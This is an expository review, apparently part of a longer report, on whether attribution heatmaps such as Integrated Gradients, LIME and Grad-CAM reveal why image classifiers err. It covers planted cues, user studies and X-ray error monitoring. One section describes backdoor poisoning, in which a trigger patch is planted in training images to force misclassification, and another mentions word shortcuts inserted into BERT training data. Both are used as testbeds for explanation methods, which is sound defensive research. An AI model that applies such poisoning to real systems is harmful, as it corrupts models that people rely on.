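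For the background fault, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal, so it had learned to use them. They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the background, using the similarity index, on which 1 means identical. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70 and LIME scored 0.59. Against a second ideal heatmap, which weighted the background by the scores it received when the animal was absent, LIME scored 0.88 and Integrated Gradients 0.85. Both methods therefore revealed the background, and neither was consistently better.

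These images showed each animal on its usual background, so the network got nearly all of them right. An image of a bird in front of bamboo would have been a better test of whether the methods find the cause of an error.

The ideal heatmap may also be wrong. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the animals alone and also on the backgrounds alone. A heatmap that put some weight on the dog could therefore have been correct, and the test would have penalised it. They also point out that cutting the dog out of a heatmap leaves a dog-shaped hole, whose outline is evidence of a dog.

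The heatmaps were much less useful when the planted fault was wrong training labels. Heatmaps from the faulty and sound networks then had the similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 reported earlier. But similar heatmaps may sometimes have been correct. The faulty network's training accuracy was about 93%. If that accuracy was measured against the flipped labels, the network could have given up to 68% of the mislabelled images their true class. Both networks would then have been right about those images, possibly for the same reasons.

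The test with unfamiliar images suggests another reason for caution. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images, to networks trained on other kinds of images. A digit classifier can only answer with a digit, so every answer it gives for a shirt is wrong. The table compares these networks' heatmaps with those from a network trained on clothes.

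| Network given the clothes | Integrated Gradients, similarity | Integrated Gradients, rank correlation | LIME, similarity | LIME, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on digits | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Trained on birds and dogs | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The Integrated Gradients heatmaps looked fairly similar even though their pixel rankings were unrelated. The black baseline probably explains much of the similarity, because black pixels score 0 and so the shape of the shirt appears in the heatmap whatever the network has learned. The high similarity for mislabelled images might also hide different rankings. The visual similarity is still a problem for a tester who compares heatmaps by eye, because the heatmap for a meaningless answer looks much like the heatmap for a sensible one.

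### Damaged weights and the randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues imitated a bug that overwrites a trained network's weights. They took VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random starting values layer by layer, from the last to the first. At each stage, they compared the new heatmap with the original. This model-randomisation test applies to any attribution method.

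Several methods failed a test in which researchers randomised the network's upper layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap as before, and so did some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The upper layers play a large part in choosing between classes, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on them can't explain why a network answered "9" instead of "5". Integrated Gradients and LIME were among the methods that did better.

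Passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the network's weights. Suppose a program used the weights to seed a random number generator and gave each pixel one of the resulting numbers. Its heatmaps would explain nothing, but it would pass because they would change completely whenever the weights changed. The test can therefore rule methods out, but it can't show which of two passing methods is more faithful, or whether either has found the cause of a particular error.

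### What participants relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. The participants saw images, predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The heatmaps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, but not LIME. One of the faulty models had learned to link each breed with a background, such as beagles with a canyon. The table shows the average ratings.

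| Heatmap | Sound model | Model that used backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Integrated Gradients had marked the misleading background in the birds-and-dogs test, but people who saw its heatmaps still rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one.

Participants rejected the other faulty models much more firmly. These models had been trained on random labels, had a randomised last layer or were tested on breeds absent from their training data. But participants mostly cited the wrong predictions rather than the heatmaps. Spotting wrong predictions wouldn't help someone who already knows that a prediction is wrong and wants to know why. The researchers add that people who can't recognise dog breeds might rely on the heatmaps more.

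### Cues that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when users, unlike the researchers in the background test, don't know where to look. They planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in training with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

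The researchers used a measure they call the spurious score to confirm that a network relied on a cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and calculated the share that switched to that class. They classed a network as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

Adding the tag therefore usually made a faulty network give a wrong answer. The paper's examples include a tagged X-ray from each of five age groups, so many of the tagged images were probably misclassified, although the results don't separate these from the rest. The table gives the similarities for Integrated Gradients with the hospital tag. The study did not test LIME.

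| Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal heatmap of the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and the same ideal heatmap | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Faulty and sound networks, both on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and sound networks, both on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The second row is a serious problem for anyone explaining an error, because Integrated Gradients marked the tag in the dog photographs almost as clearly for a network that ignored it (0.77) as for one that relied on it (0.79). A tester who saw the tag marked would have little reason to conclude that it had caused the mistake. The gap between the two networks was wider on hand X-rays. For the blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed the fault, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

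A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *Feature salience* (2026) compared networks trained with a watermark associated with one class, a watermark balanced across the classes, or no watermark. It tested Integrated Gradients and four other methods, but not LIME, and concluded that the explanations depend more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how informative it is for the task.

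The last row of the table is harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that heatmaps of untagged images don't reveal an unknown cue. But similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak on their own scale, so the two networks' heatmaps differed. People may not have been able to interpret the difference because the images had no tag for the heatmaps to highlight.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, used simple images of shapes to train 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to judge from a network's Integrated Gradients heatmaps whether that network relied on the cue. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with flat shapes and at least 98% of the time with three-dimensional ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With three-dimensional shapes,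 the classifier did about as well on images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it, although those heatmaps showed nothing that a person would notice.

Heatmaps can therefore contain evidence of a fault even when people can't see that evidence. But the classifier had to learn from 70 networks with the same planted cue and 70 without it. Someone trying to explain an error doesn't have such a collection and would already need to know the cue to build one.

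Cardozo and colleagues also question the similarity index. They compared artificial heatmaps with an ideal one, and pure noise scored 0.965, close to the perfect score of 1. Adebayo and colleagues had reported values near 0 for random images, so what a score means seems to depend on the images and on how the researchers scale the heatmaps. It is safer to compare scores within one row of a table than to rely on any fixed threshold for "similar".

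The 2022 study also included 200 participants, some of whom were warned in advance that the model might rely on a misleading cue. Only the group that received this warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names. The group that received the warning and saw SmoothGrad heatmaps did not reject it. No participants saw explanations from Integrated Gradients or LIME.

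### Forcing the network to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues designed a test in which a network could not succeed without the planted cue. They collected photographs of similar bird species and gave each image one of two labels at random, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. They then altered every image with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or shifting the colours in a stripe. A network that did not use the alteration would average only 50% accuracy and have essentially no chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images.

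The researchers trained 100 networks and kept the 70% that reached 95% accuracy. These networks nearly always matched the random labels but got the actual species wrong about half the time, and the researchers knew the cause of each error.

The score was the share of the total absolute attribution that fell in the part of the image where the alteration could occur. It should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. The five included LIME but not Integrated Gradients. GradientSHAP, which averages a calculation similar to Integrated Gradients over many baselines, did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Pixels inside the region therefore scored about 3.3 times as high, on average, as pixels outside it.

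The 100% target is strict because small scores add up over a large area. Suppose a watermark region covers 5% of the image and its pixels score 20 times as high as the rest. A person would see the region at once, yet its share of the total score would be only 1/(1 + 0.95), or 51%. A low share can therefore come from a noisy heatmap that still highlights the cue.

Two of the other results don't depend on this target. First, the methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the answer. Zhou and colleagues note that LIME can hide a watermark by covering it but can't easily create one where there is none. Black baselines cause a similar problem for Integrated Gradients, as the 5 without a tail showed. Second, the methods didn't consistently give more weight to an alteration as the researchers made it more visible, except for GradientSHAP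 on watermarks. GradientSHAP did worse on faint watermarks, which a tester would most need help to find.

Tests with planted words also give mixed results. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted word shortcuts into the training data of text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). Some popular versions of attribution methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT, a widely used language network.

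### Triggers that cause a misclassification

A backdoor is a planted cause that makes a network misclassify on demand. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained network then behaves normally on images without the trigger. *What Do You See?* (2020) uses backdoors to test attribution methods by adding the trigger to an image so that the network misclassifies it, then checking whether the heatmap marks the trigger's location. This fits the question of errors better than a background test because the same image without the trigger shows how the network would otherwise have classified it.

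In *Explainability Matters* (2021), the trigger was over the breastbone in chest X-rays. Grad-CAM heatmaps shifted towards the trigger when it was present, and heatmaps from a middle layer of the network located it more precisely than those from the last layer. The paper suggests that this shift could lead a radiologist to question a prediction.

Whether Integrated Gradients or LIME finds a trigger may depend on the trigger's colour. Suppose one network has a small square trigger that adds 3.0 to the wrong class's margin when fully white, and proportionally less when darker. A second network has a trigger that adds 3.0 when fully black, and proportionally less when lighter. Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline, and LIME fills each superpixel with its average colour and applies no penalty.

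| Trigger | Integrated Gradients | LIME, square is its own superpixel | LIME, superpixel is half trigger and half the opposite shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Black square | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Integrated Gradients finds the white trigger but misses the black one, because black matches its baseline. LIME misses either trigger when a superpixel fits it exactly, because the default fill leaves a plain square unchanged. It detects part of the effect only when the superpixel also includes some of the surroundings. An experiment with only white triggers would greatly overstate how well Integrated Gradients finds dark ones.

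A trigger patch stamped over the lower left of a 5 also hides part of the digit, which could contribute to the error, so the trigger's location may not fully explain it. Stamping a harmless patch of the same size in the same place would show how much hiding that part of the digit matters.

### Both methods on the same known features

Katakam's benchmark, described earlier, tested both methods on artificial tables of 20 features. LIME did better on the linear task and Integrated Gradients did better on the other two tasks, both by rank correlation and by two other measures. The first is the share of the attribution that went to irrelevant features, where lower is better, and the second is the share of the most important features that each method found.

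| Task | Irrelevant share, Integrated Gradients | Irrelevant share, LIME | Irrelevant share if spread evenly | Top features found, Integrated Gradients | Top features found, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25% | 17% | 75% | 69% | 92% |
| Nonlinear, few relevant features | 45% | 62% | 75% | 44% | 42% |
| Interactions between features | 53% | 63% | 70% | 46% | 37% |

On the interaction task, both methods gave more than half of the attribution to features that had no effect on the correct answer, even though Katakam included only inputs that the network classified correctly. Some of that attribution may be accurate, because the labels contained random noise and Katakam reports that the network reached 100% accuracy on its training data. To memorise the noisy labels, the network probably had to use some of the irrelevant features. Katakam's design did not force the network to use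 only the relevant features, whereas the random labels in Zhou and colleagues' experiment did.

The differences almost disappeared on real data about incomes and credit card defaults, where Katakam used the remove-and-retrain test described earlier. Lower scores are better on this test. Integrated Gradients scored 0.394 on incomes and 0.381 on defaults, while LIME scored 0.395 and 0.374. The test could miss differences between explanations of single predictions. Still, a method that does clearly better on an artificial task may have no advantage on a real one.

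### From planted cues to natural errors

A planted cue is usually much stronger than the causes of a natural error, so finding it is weak evidence that a method can separate several moderate causes. Suppose each region's score contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A trigger that adds 3.0 to the margin would rank first almost every time. In the earlier example of a 5 misread as a 9, the closing stroke adds 0.60 and the left stroke adds 0.50, and the same random error would reverse their order about 24% of the time.

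Natural causes of error also take forms that were missing from the tests where the methods succeeded. The cause may be a blur over the whole background, a missing stroke or a labelling mistake in the training set, and the heatmaps did worse on each of these than on a tag or a patch of sky. Failure on a planted cue therefore predicts how a method will do on natural causes better than success does. If a method can't find a cue that the network must be using, there is little reason to trust it on subtler ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real analysis, developers train a network that has to use a known feature and check that their chosen method marks it.

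Someone with a misclassified image has one advantage over the users in the 2022 study. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the attribution on an image that contains the suspected cue, for the class that the cue supports. If a visible cue caused the error, the misclassified image already contains it, and the class to explain is the wrong one that the network predicted. The heatmap may still give a false alarm by marking a conspicuous tag that had no effect.

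The spurious score can help check whether a marked feature caused an error. Suppose Integrated Gradients and LIME both mark a hospital tag on a misclassified X-ray. A tester can paste the tag onto 200 X-rays that the network correctly assigns to other classes. If 170 of them switch to the same wrong class, the tag very likely caused the original error. If only 10 switch, both methods probably marked the tag because it stands out.

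## Do heatmaps help people or monitoring systems catch errors?

Noticing that a prediction is wrong is a different task from understanding why it is wrong. A tester with a labelled test set already knows which predictions are wrong and wants to know why. A radiologist reading a classifier's output has no label to check it against, so the heatmap would first have to show that the prediction is wrong. The software-engineering researchers who voted on digit heatmaps knew that the network had misclassified every digit, so their votes are only about explaining known errors.

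### A husky in the snow

The paper that introduced LIME reports an early experiment in favour of heatmaps, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple model on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

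Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right. The other two were a husky in snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered again.

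| Students who | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the sample is small, but at least 13 students mentioned the snow only after seeing the explanations, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem, because some students might have spotted the snow just by looking at the photographs a second time. Twelve had already spotted it on the first look.

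The fault was also unusually easy to show in a heatmap, because the classifier relied on one cue that filled a large part of the picture. The wolf that it called a husky is harder to show, because the error was caused by missing snow and LIME can't highlight something absent from the image.

The experiment is evidence that explanations help people understand a classifier. It doesn't show whether explanations help people notice the classifier's errors, because the students did not have to pick out the two wrong predictions.

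In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One relied on clues such as author names and scored 94% on the original test set but only 57% on new web pages. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 89% and 69%. People who saw explanations for a few posts were good at choosing the second classifier, although test accuracy alone would have favoured the first. The explanations were useful for deciding which model to deploy, but the task didn't require anyone to recognise a particular wrong answer.

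### Accepting or rejecting a single prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether people notice errors. They showed participants an image, the label that the network ResNet-34 gave it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Of the 320 participants, 161 judged ImageNet photographs and 159 judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Each participant worked with one kind of help:

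- *Confidence only*: no explanation beyond the confidence score.
- *Grad-CAM*: a heatmap based on gradients.
- *Extremal Perturbation*: a heatmap of a small set of pixels chosen to maximise the network's confidence in its label.
- *Salient object*: a heatmap from a separate network that marks the most prominent object and ignores the classifier.
- *Nearest examples*: the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

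The researchers did not test LIME, and they dropped Integrated Gradients after a pilot study because its heatmaps were too noisy to be useful. The table shows the share of natural images that participants judged correctly. When the network was wrong, judging correctly meant rejecting its label.

| Help | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong | Dogs, network right | Dogs, network wrong |
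|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 86% | 61% | 75% | 42% |
| Grad-CAM | 89% | 59% | 78% | 39% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 87% | 60% | 79% | 32% |
| Salient object | 84% | 60% | 71% | 46% |
| Nearest examples | 89% | 63% | 80% | 33% |

On ImageNet, none of the heatmaps helped people reject wrong labels. Each figure for wrong labels is based on roughly 300 answers, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the differences between 59% and 63% could easily be due to chance.

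On dog images, Extremal Perturbation heatmaps seem to have made people worse at catching errors. People who saw the heatmaps rejected 32% of the wrong labels, compared with 42% for people who saw only the confidence score, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. They also accepted slightly more of the correct labels, so the heatmaps mostly made people more willing to accept a label, whether or not it was correct.

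The salient-object heatmap is a useful comparison because it contains no information about the classifier. People who saw it caught about as many errors on ImageNet as people who saw Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, and more errors on dog images. The experiment therefore found no evidence that people notice more errors when a heatmap depends on the classifier.

Heatmaps would be most valuable for catching confident errors, which a confidence score can't reveal. When the network was wrong with at least 80% confidence, people judging ImageNet images rejected its label 43% of the time with the score alone, 40% with Grad-CAM and 37% with Extremal Perturbation. On dog images, the figures were 26%, 20% and 15%.

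Heatmaps can improve people's overall accuracy without helping them catch more errors. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results to match the actual mix of ImageNet photographs, people were right 84.8% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88.8% with Grad-CAM. The improvement came mainly from accepting correct labels, because the network classifies most of those photographs correctly. With Grad-CAM, people accepted 98% of the correct labels the network gave with high confidence, up from 92%, but rejected 78% of the wrong labels it gave with low confidence, down from 79%.

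The nearest examples did best on ImageNet, probably because they show what the predicted class looks like. In one case, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and three photographs of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacks. A heatmap can mark the bird, but that would be reasonable whether the label was right or wrong. With dogs, the nearest examples often came from a breed that looked almost identical to the true one, and people accepted the wrong label more often.

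Heatmaps that located the object more accurately were hardly more useful. Nguyen and colleagues compared three standard location scores with people's accuracy, and the correlation never exceeded 0.22. They calculated these scores only for correctly classified images, so the result may not extend to misclassified ones.

### Highlighting that makes an error look less wrong

By making an error easier to understand, an explanation can also make it harder to recognise as an error. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) asked 163 people to rate their agreement that a network had labelled photographs correctly, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person saw 24 misclassified photographs and 8 correctly classified ones, and each label came with a similar training image. For half of the errors, the researchers also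 drew boxes around an important region of the photograph and the matching region of the training image, using class activation mapping, a method closely related to Grad-CAM.

People recognised most of the errors with or without boxes. But in one of the two sets of 12 errors, four labels were ambiguous, and people rated these 3.04 on average with boxes and 2.83 without. One of the ambiguous photographs shows a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network labelled "lemon". A box around a lemon explains the label well and also makes it look more reasonable. Kenny and colleagues consider this appropriate, because such a photograph could plausibly have several labels.

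The evidence for the effect is weak. The researchers identified the ambiguous photographs only after seeing the ratings, and their p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

People looking for a fault can also read too much into an explanation. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine learning practitioners an interface with several kinds of visual and textual explanation. Two-thirds of them identified bugs, but some misread explanations and blamed the wrong bug because of confirmation bias. The participants could combine different explanations, so these results can't be attributed to heatmaps alone.

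Earlier interviews by Balayn and colleagues suggest a way to guard against such mistakes. Practitioners formed a hypothesis from one image, then checked it on others. If a heatmap for a woodpecker marks the cactus the bird is sitting on, a tester can check whether the classifier also uses cacti in other photographs of that woodpecker species.

### Monitoring a classifier at a new hospital

Software might find warnings in heatmaps that people miss. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this on two networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They trained both on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested them on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made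 303,768 decisions, each about whether one X-ray showed a particular finding, such as a collapsed lung.

A network flags a finding when its logit exceeds a threshold tuned at the training hospital. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a heatmap that could separate the wrong flags from the right ones would be useful.

The researchers reduced each heatmap to a single number, which they call anatomical enrichment:

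enrichment = (share of positive attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

Enrichment is the chest's share of the attribution divided by its share of the image. If the chest contains 90% of the attribution and covers 60% of the image, enrichment is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image makes scores comparable between hospitals that frame the chest differently. A network that relied on a tag in the corner would score lower, so low enrichment might warn of an error.

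They measured how well a number detects wrong flags by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In the table, confidence is the distance between a finding's logit and its threshold. All the figures are for DenseNet-121, and the LIME figures come from at most 500 X-rays per site.

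| Number used to detect wrong flags | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment, Grad-CAM | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Enrichment, LIME | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |

Enrichment did no better than chance at the training hospital or Stanford. It was informative in Hanoi, but less so than confidence, which requires no heatmap. For the transformer, Grad-CAM enrichment scored between 0.522 and 0.536 at all three sites.

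Even a weak signal could help if it revealed errors that confidence does not. Chapagai and colleagues therefore built a detector that uses the network's confidence and the similarity between its outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image. They calibrated versions with and without Grad-CAM enrichment on half of the test patients from the training hospital. For DenseNet-121, adding enrichment changed the area under the curve by +0.002 at the training hospital, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. For the transformer, the changes ranged from almost zero to +0.005.

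The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was below 0.011 for both networks at every site. A gain of 0.011 would mean putting about 11 more pairs in the right order out of 1,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong flag.

Wrong flags were hard to detect because their heatmaps looked much like those of correct flags. For DenseNet-121, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both wrong and correct flags at every site, and fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1. The network's false alarms usually came from parts of the chest with features it associated with disease.

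The detector did worse in Hanoi because the relationship between enrichment and correctness had reversed. At the training hospital, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong than other flags of similar confidence, so the detector treated high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were more likely to be right.

Much of this reversal probably comes from differences in which findings the network flagged and how often it was wrong about each. Suppose a network flags 100 enlarged hearts, all with an enrichment of 1.8, and 100 nodules, all with 1.4. If 70 of the heart flags and 30 of the nodule flags are right, the area under the curve is 0.70. If 30 heart flags and 70 nodule flags are right at another hospital, the area there is 0.30. At both hospitals, enrichment can't separate right from wrong flags for either finding,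 because every flag for the same finding has the same enrichment. In the actual data, DenseNet-121's enrichment separated right from wrong flags better than chance in only 3 of the 20 combinations of finding and site that had enough flags to analyse.

Recalibrating the detector with labels from Hanoi corrected the direction, but adding enrichment then improved the area by only 0.009, with a confidence interval that included zero. Recalibration helped more with findings the networks had missed. For these, adding enrichment raised the area by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. Recalibration requires labelled cases from each new hospital, and Chapagai and colleagues argue that such cases are better used to adjust thresholds and confidence scores.

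For DenseNet-121, before Grad-CAM discards negative values, the heatmap's total is proportional to the finding's logit minus a constant. The total therefore adds no information to the logit, and only the location of the attribution could reveal more. The same is true of Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, because of completeness.

Enrichment is a very coarse measure of location. A heatmap centred on the wrong lung can score as well as one centred on the correct lung, so the study doesn't rule out a better summary. But Grad-CAM also often marked the wrong place within the chest. On 520 findings at Stanford, its highest point fell inside the area outlined by radiologists for 58% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38% with the transformer. Points chosen by other radiologists fell inside that area for 89%.

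### Which explainers agreed on the X-rays

Chapagai and colleagues also compared the enrichment from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP for the same flags. They calculated SHAP with expected gradients, a method related to Integrated Gradients, using 50 other X-rays as baselines. The correlation between LIME and SHAP is therefore the closest the study comes to comparing LIME with Integrated Gradients.

The network can affect which methods agree. For DenseNet-121, LIME correlated weakly with Grad-CAM and SHAP (rank correlations of 0.063 to 0.454 across the sites), while Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated with each other at 0.657 to 0.792. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately, at 0.508 to 0.615, and Grad-CAM correlated with them at only 0.079 to 0.222.

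These correlations compare one number per heatmap, so they don't measure whether the heatmaps overlap. If LIME always marked the left lung and SHAP always marked the right one, their enrichment could still correlate perfectly. The correlation could also be weak even if both methods marked the same spot on every X-ray, because they might differ in how much faint attribution they scatter outside the chest.

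The settings may also explain some of the disagreement, since LIME replaced missing regions with zeros while SHAP used other X-rays as its reference. About half to two-thirds of the flags were wrong, so errors influence these correlations much more than they would a typical test-set average. But the researchers did not calculate correlations separately for right and wrong flags.

### Could disagreement itself be a warning?

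If two methods explain a prediction differently, a monitoring system could treat the difference as a sign that the prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

Disagreement between Integrated Gradients and LIME can't identify errors by itself, because adding a constant to the margin changes neither method's scores. In the earlier two-region example, the network misclassifies the image by a margin of 1.1, and the two methods rank the regions in opposite orders. Subtracting 1.2 from the margin would make the network right but leave the disagreement unchanged.

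Disagreement between Integrated Gradients and LIME could still be more common on errors in practice. For instance, networks might make more mistakes on images where many regions interact, and when the two methods' settings match, they disagree because of such interactions. Low confidence doesn't prove that an answer is wrong either, but it was the most reliable warning in the X-ray study.

To test the idea, researchers would need a labelled set with both right and wrong predictions. They could compare the two methods region by region, as suggested earlier for the misread digits, and check whether low correlations predict errors. If they explained a probability instead of a margin, softmax could make disagreement depend on confidence, so the signal might only duplicate the confidence score. They should therefore explain the margin, add disagreement to a detector that already uses confidence,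 and test the combined detector at a site not used for calibration.

### Grouping many failures by their heatmaps

Heatmaps may be more useful when engineers already have a large collection of errors and want to know what the errors have in common. A single heatmap that marks a bag on a child seat could be a coincidence, but dozens of similar ones suggest that bags confuse the network. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, describe a tool called HUDD that looks for such patterns:

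1. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heatmap for every misclassified image at each layer of the network.
2. It measures the distance between each pair of heatmaps from the same layer and repeatedly merges the closest groups of images.
3. It keeps the layer whose groups are the most tightly packed.
4. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and decides what they share, such as a closed eye in a system that tracks a driver's gaze.

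HUDD can then pick out new, unlabelled images that resemble a group, so engineers can label them and retrain the network. The study of 250 misread digits described earlier also grouped heatmaps, from Integrated Gradients and LIME, but its aim was to compare kinds of explanation rather than find causes.

Heatmaps were not the best basis for grouping failures. Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 ways of grouping failures from six networks, four for monitoring people in cars and two for driving. They took images the networks had handled correctly and altered them in known ways, such as blurring them or covering a driver's mouth with a mask, until the networks failed. They then measured each group's purity, the largest share of its images altered in the same way. For example, a group of eight blurred images and two dark ones has a purity of 80%.

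The median purity was 65% for methods based on heatmaps or on autoencoders, which compress images and then reconstruct them, and 80% for methods based on general visual features from networks trained on ImageNet. The best of these feature-based methods averaged 95%. The features describe what an image looks like, so this approach doesn't require attributions from the network that failed.

Attaoui and colleagues explain that a heatmap can't capture a cause that affects every pixel. For example, two blurred faces, one with a shadow on the mouth and the other with a shadow on the eyes, may produce different heatmaps, so the tool puts them in different groups even though blur caused both failures.

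The researchers' choice of causes put heatmaps at a disadvantage. They tested noise, blur, darkness and a change of scale on every network. These four causes affect the whole image and make up 24 of the 29 combinations of network and planted cause. Only five involved something in a particular place: a mask, a hand, sunglasses or glasses on a driver's face, or an unfamiliar object on a car seat. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well heatmaps would group failures with local causes, which are the kind heatmaps can show. It also left out Integrated Gradients and LIME.
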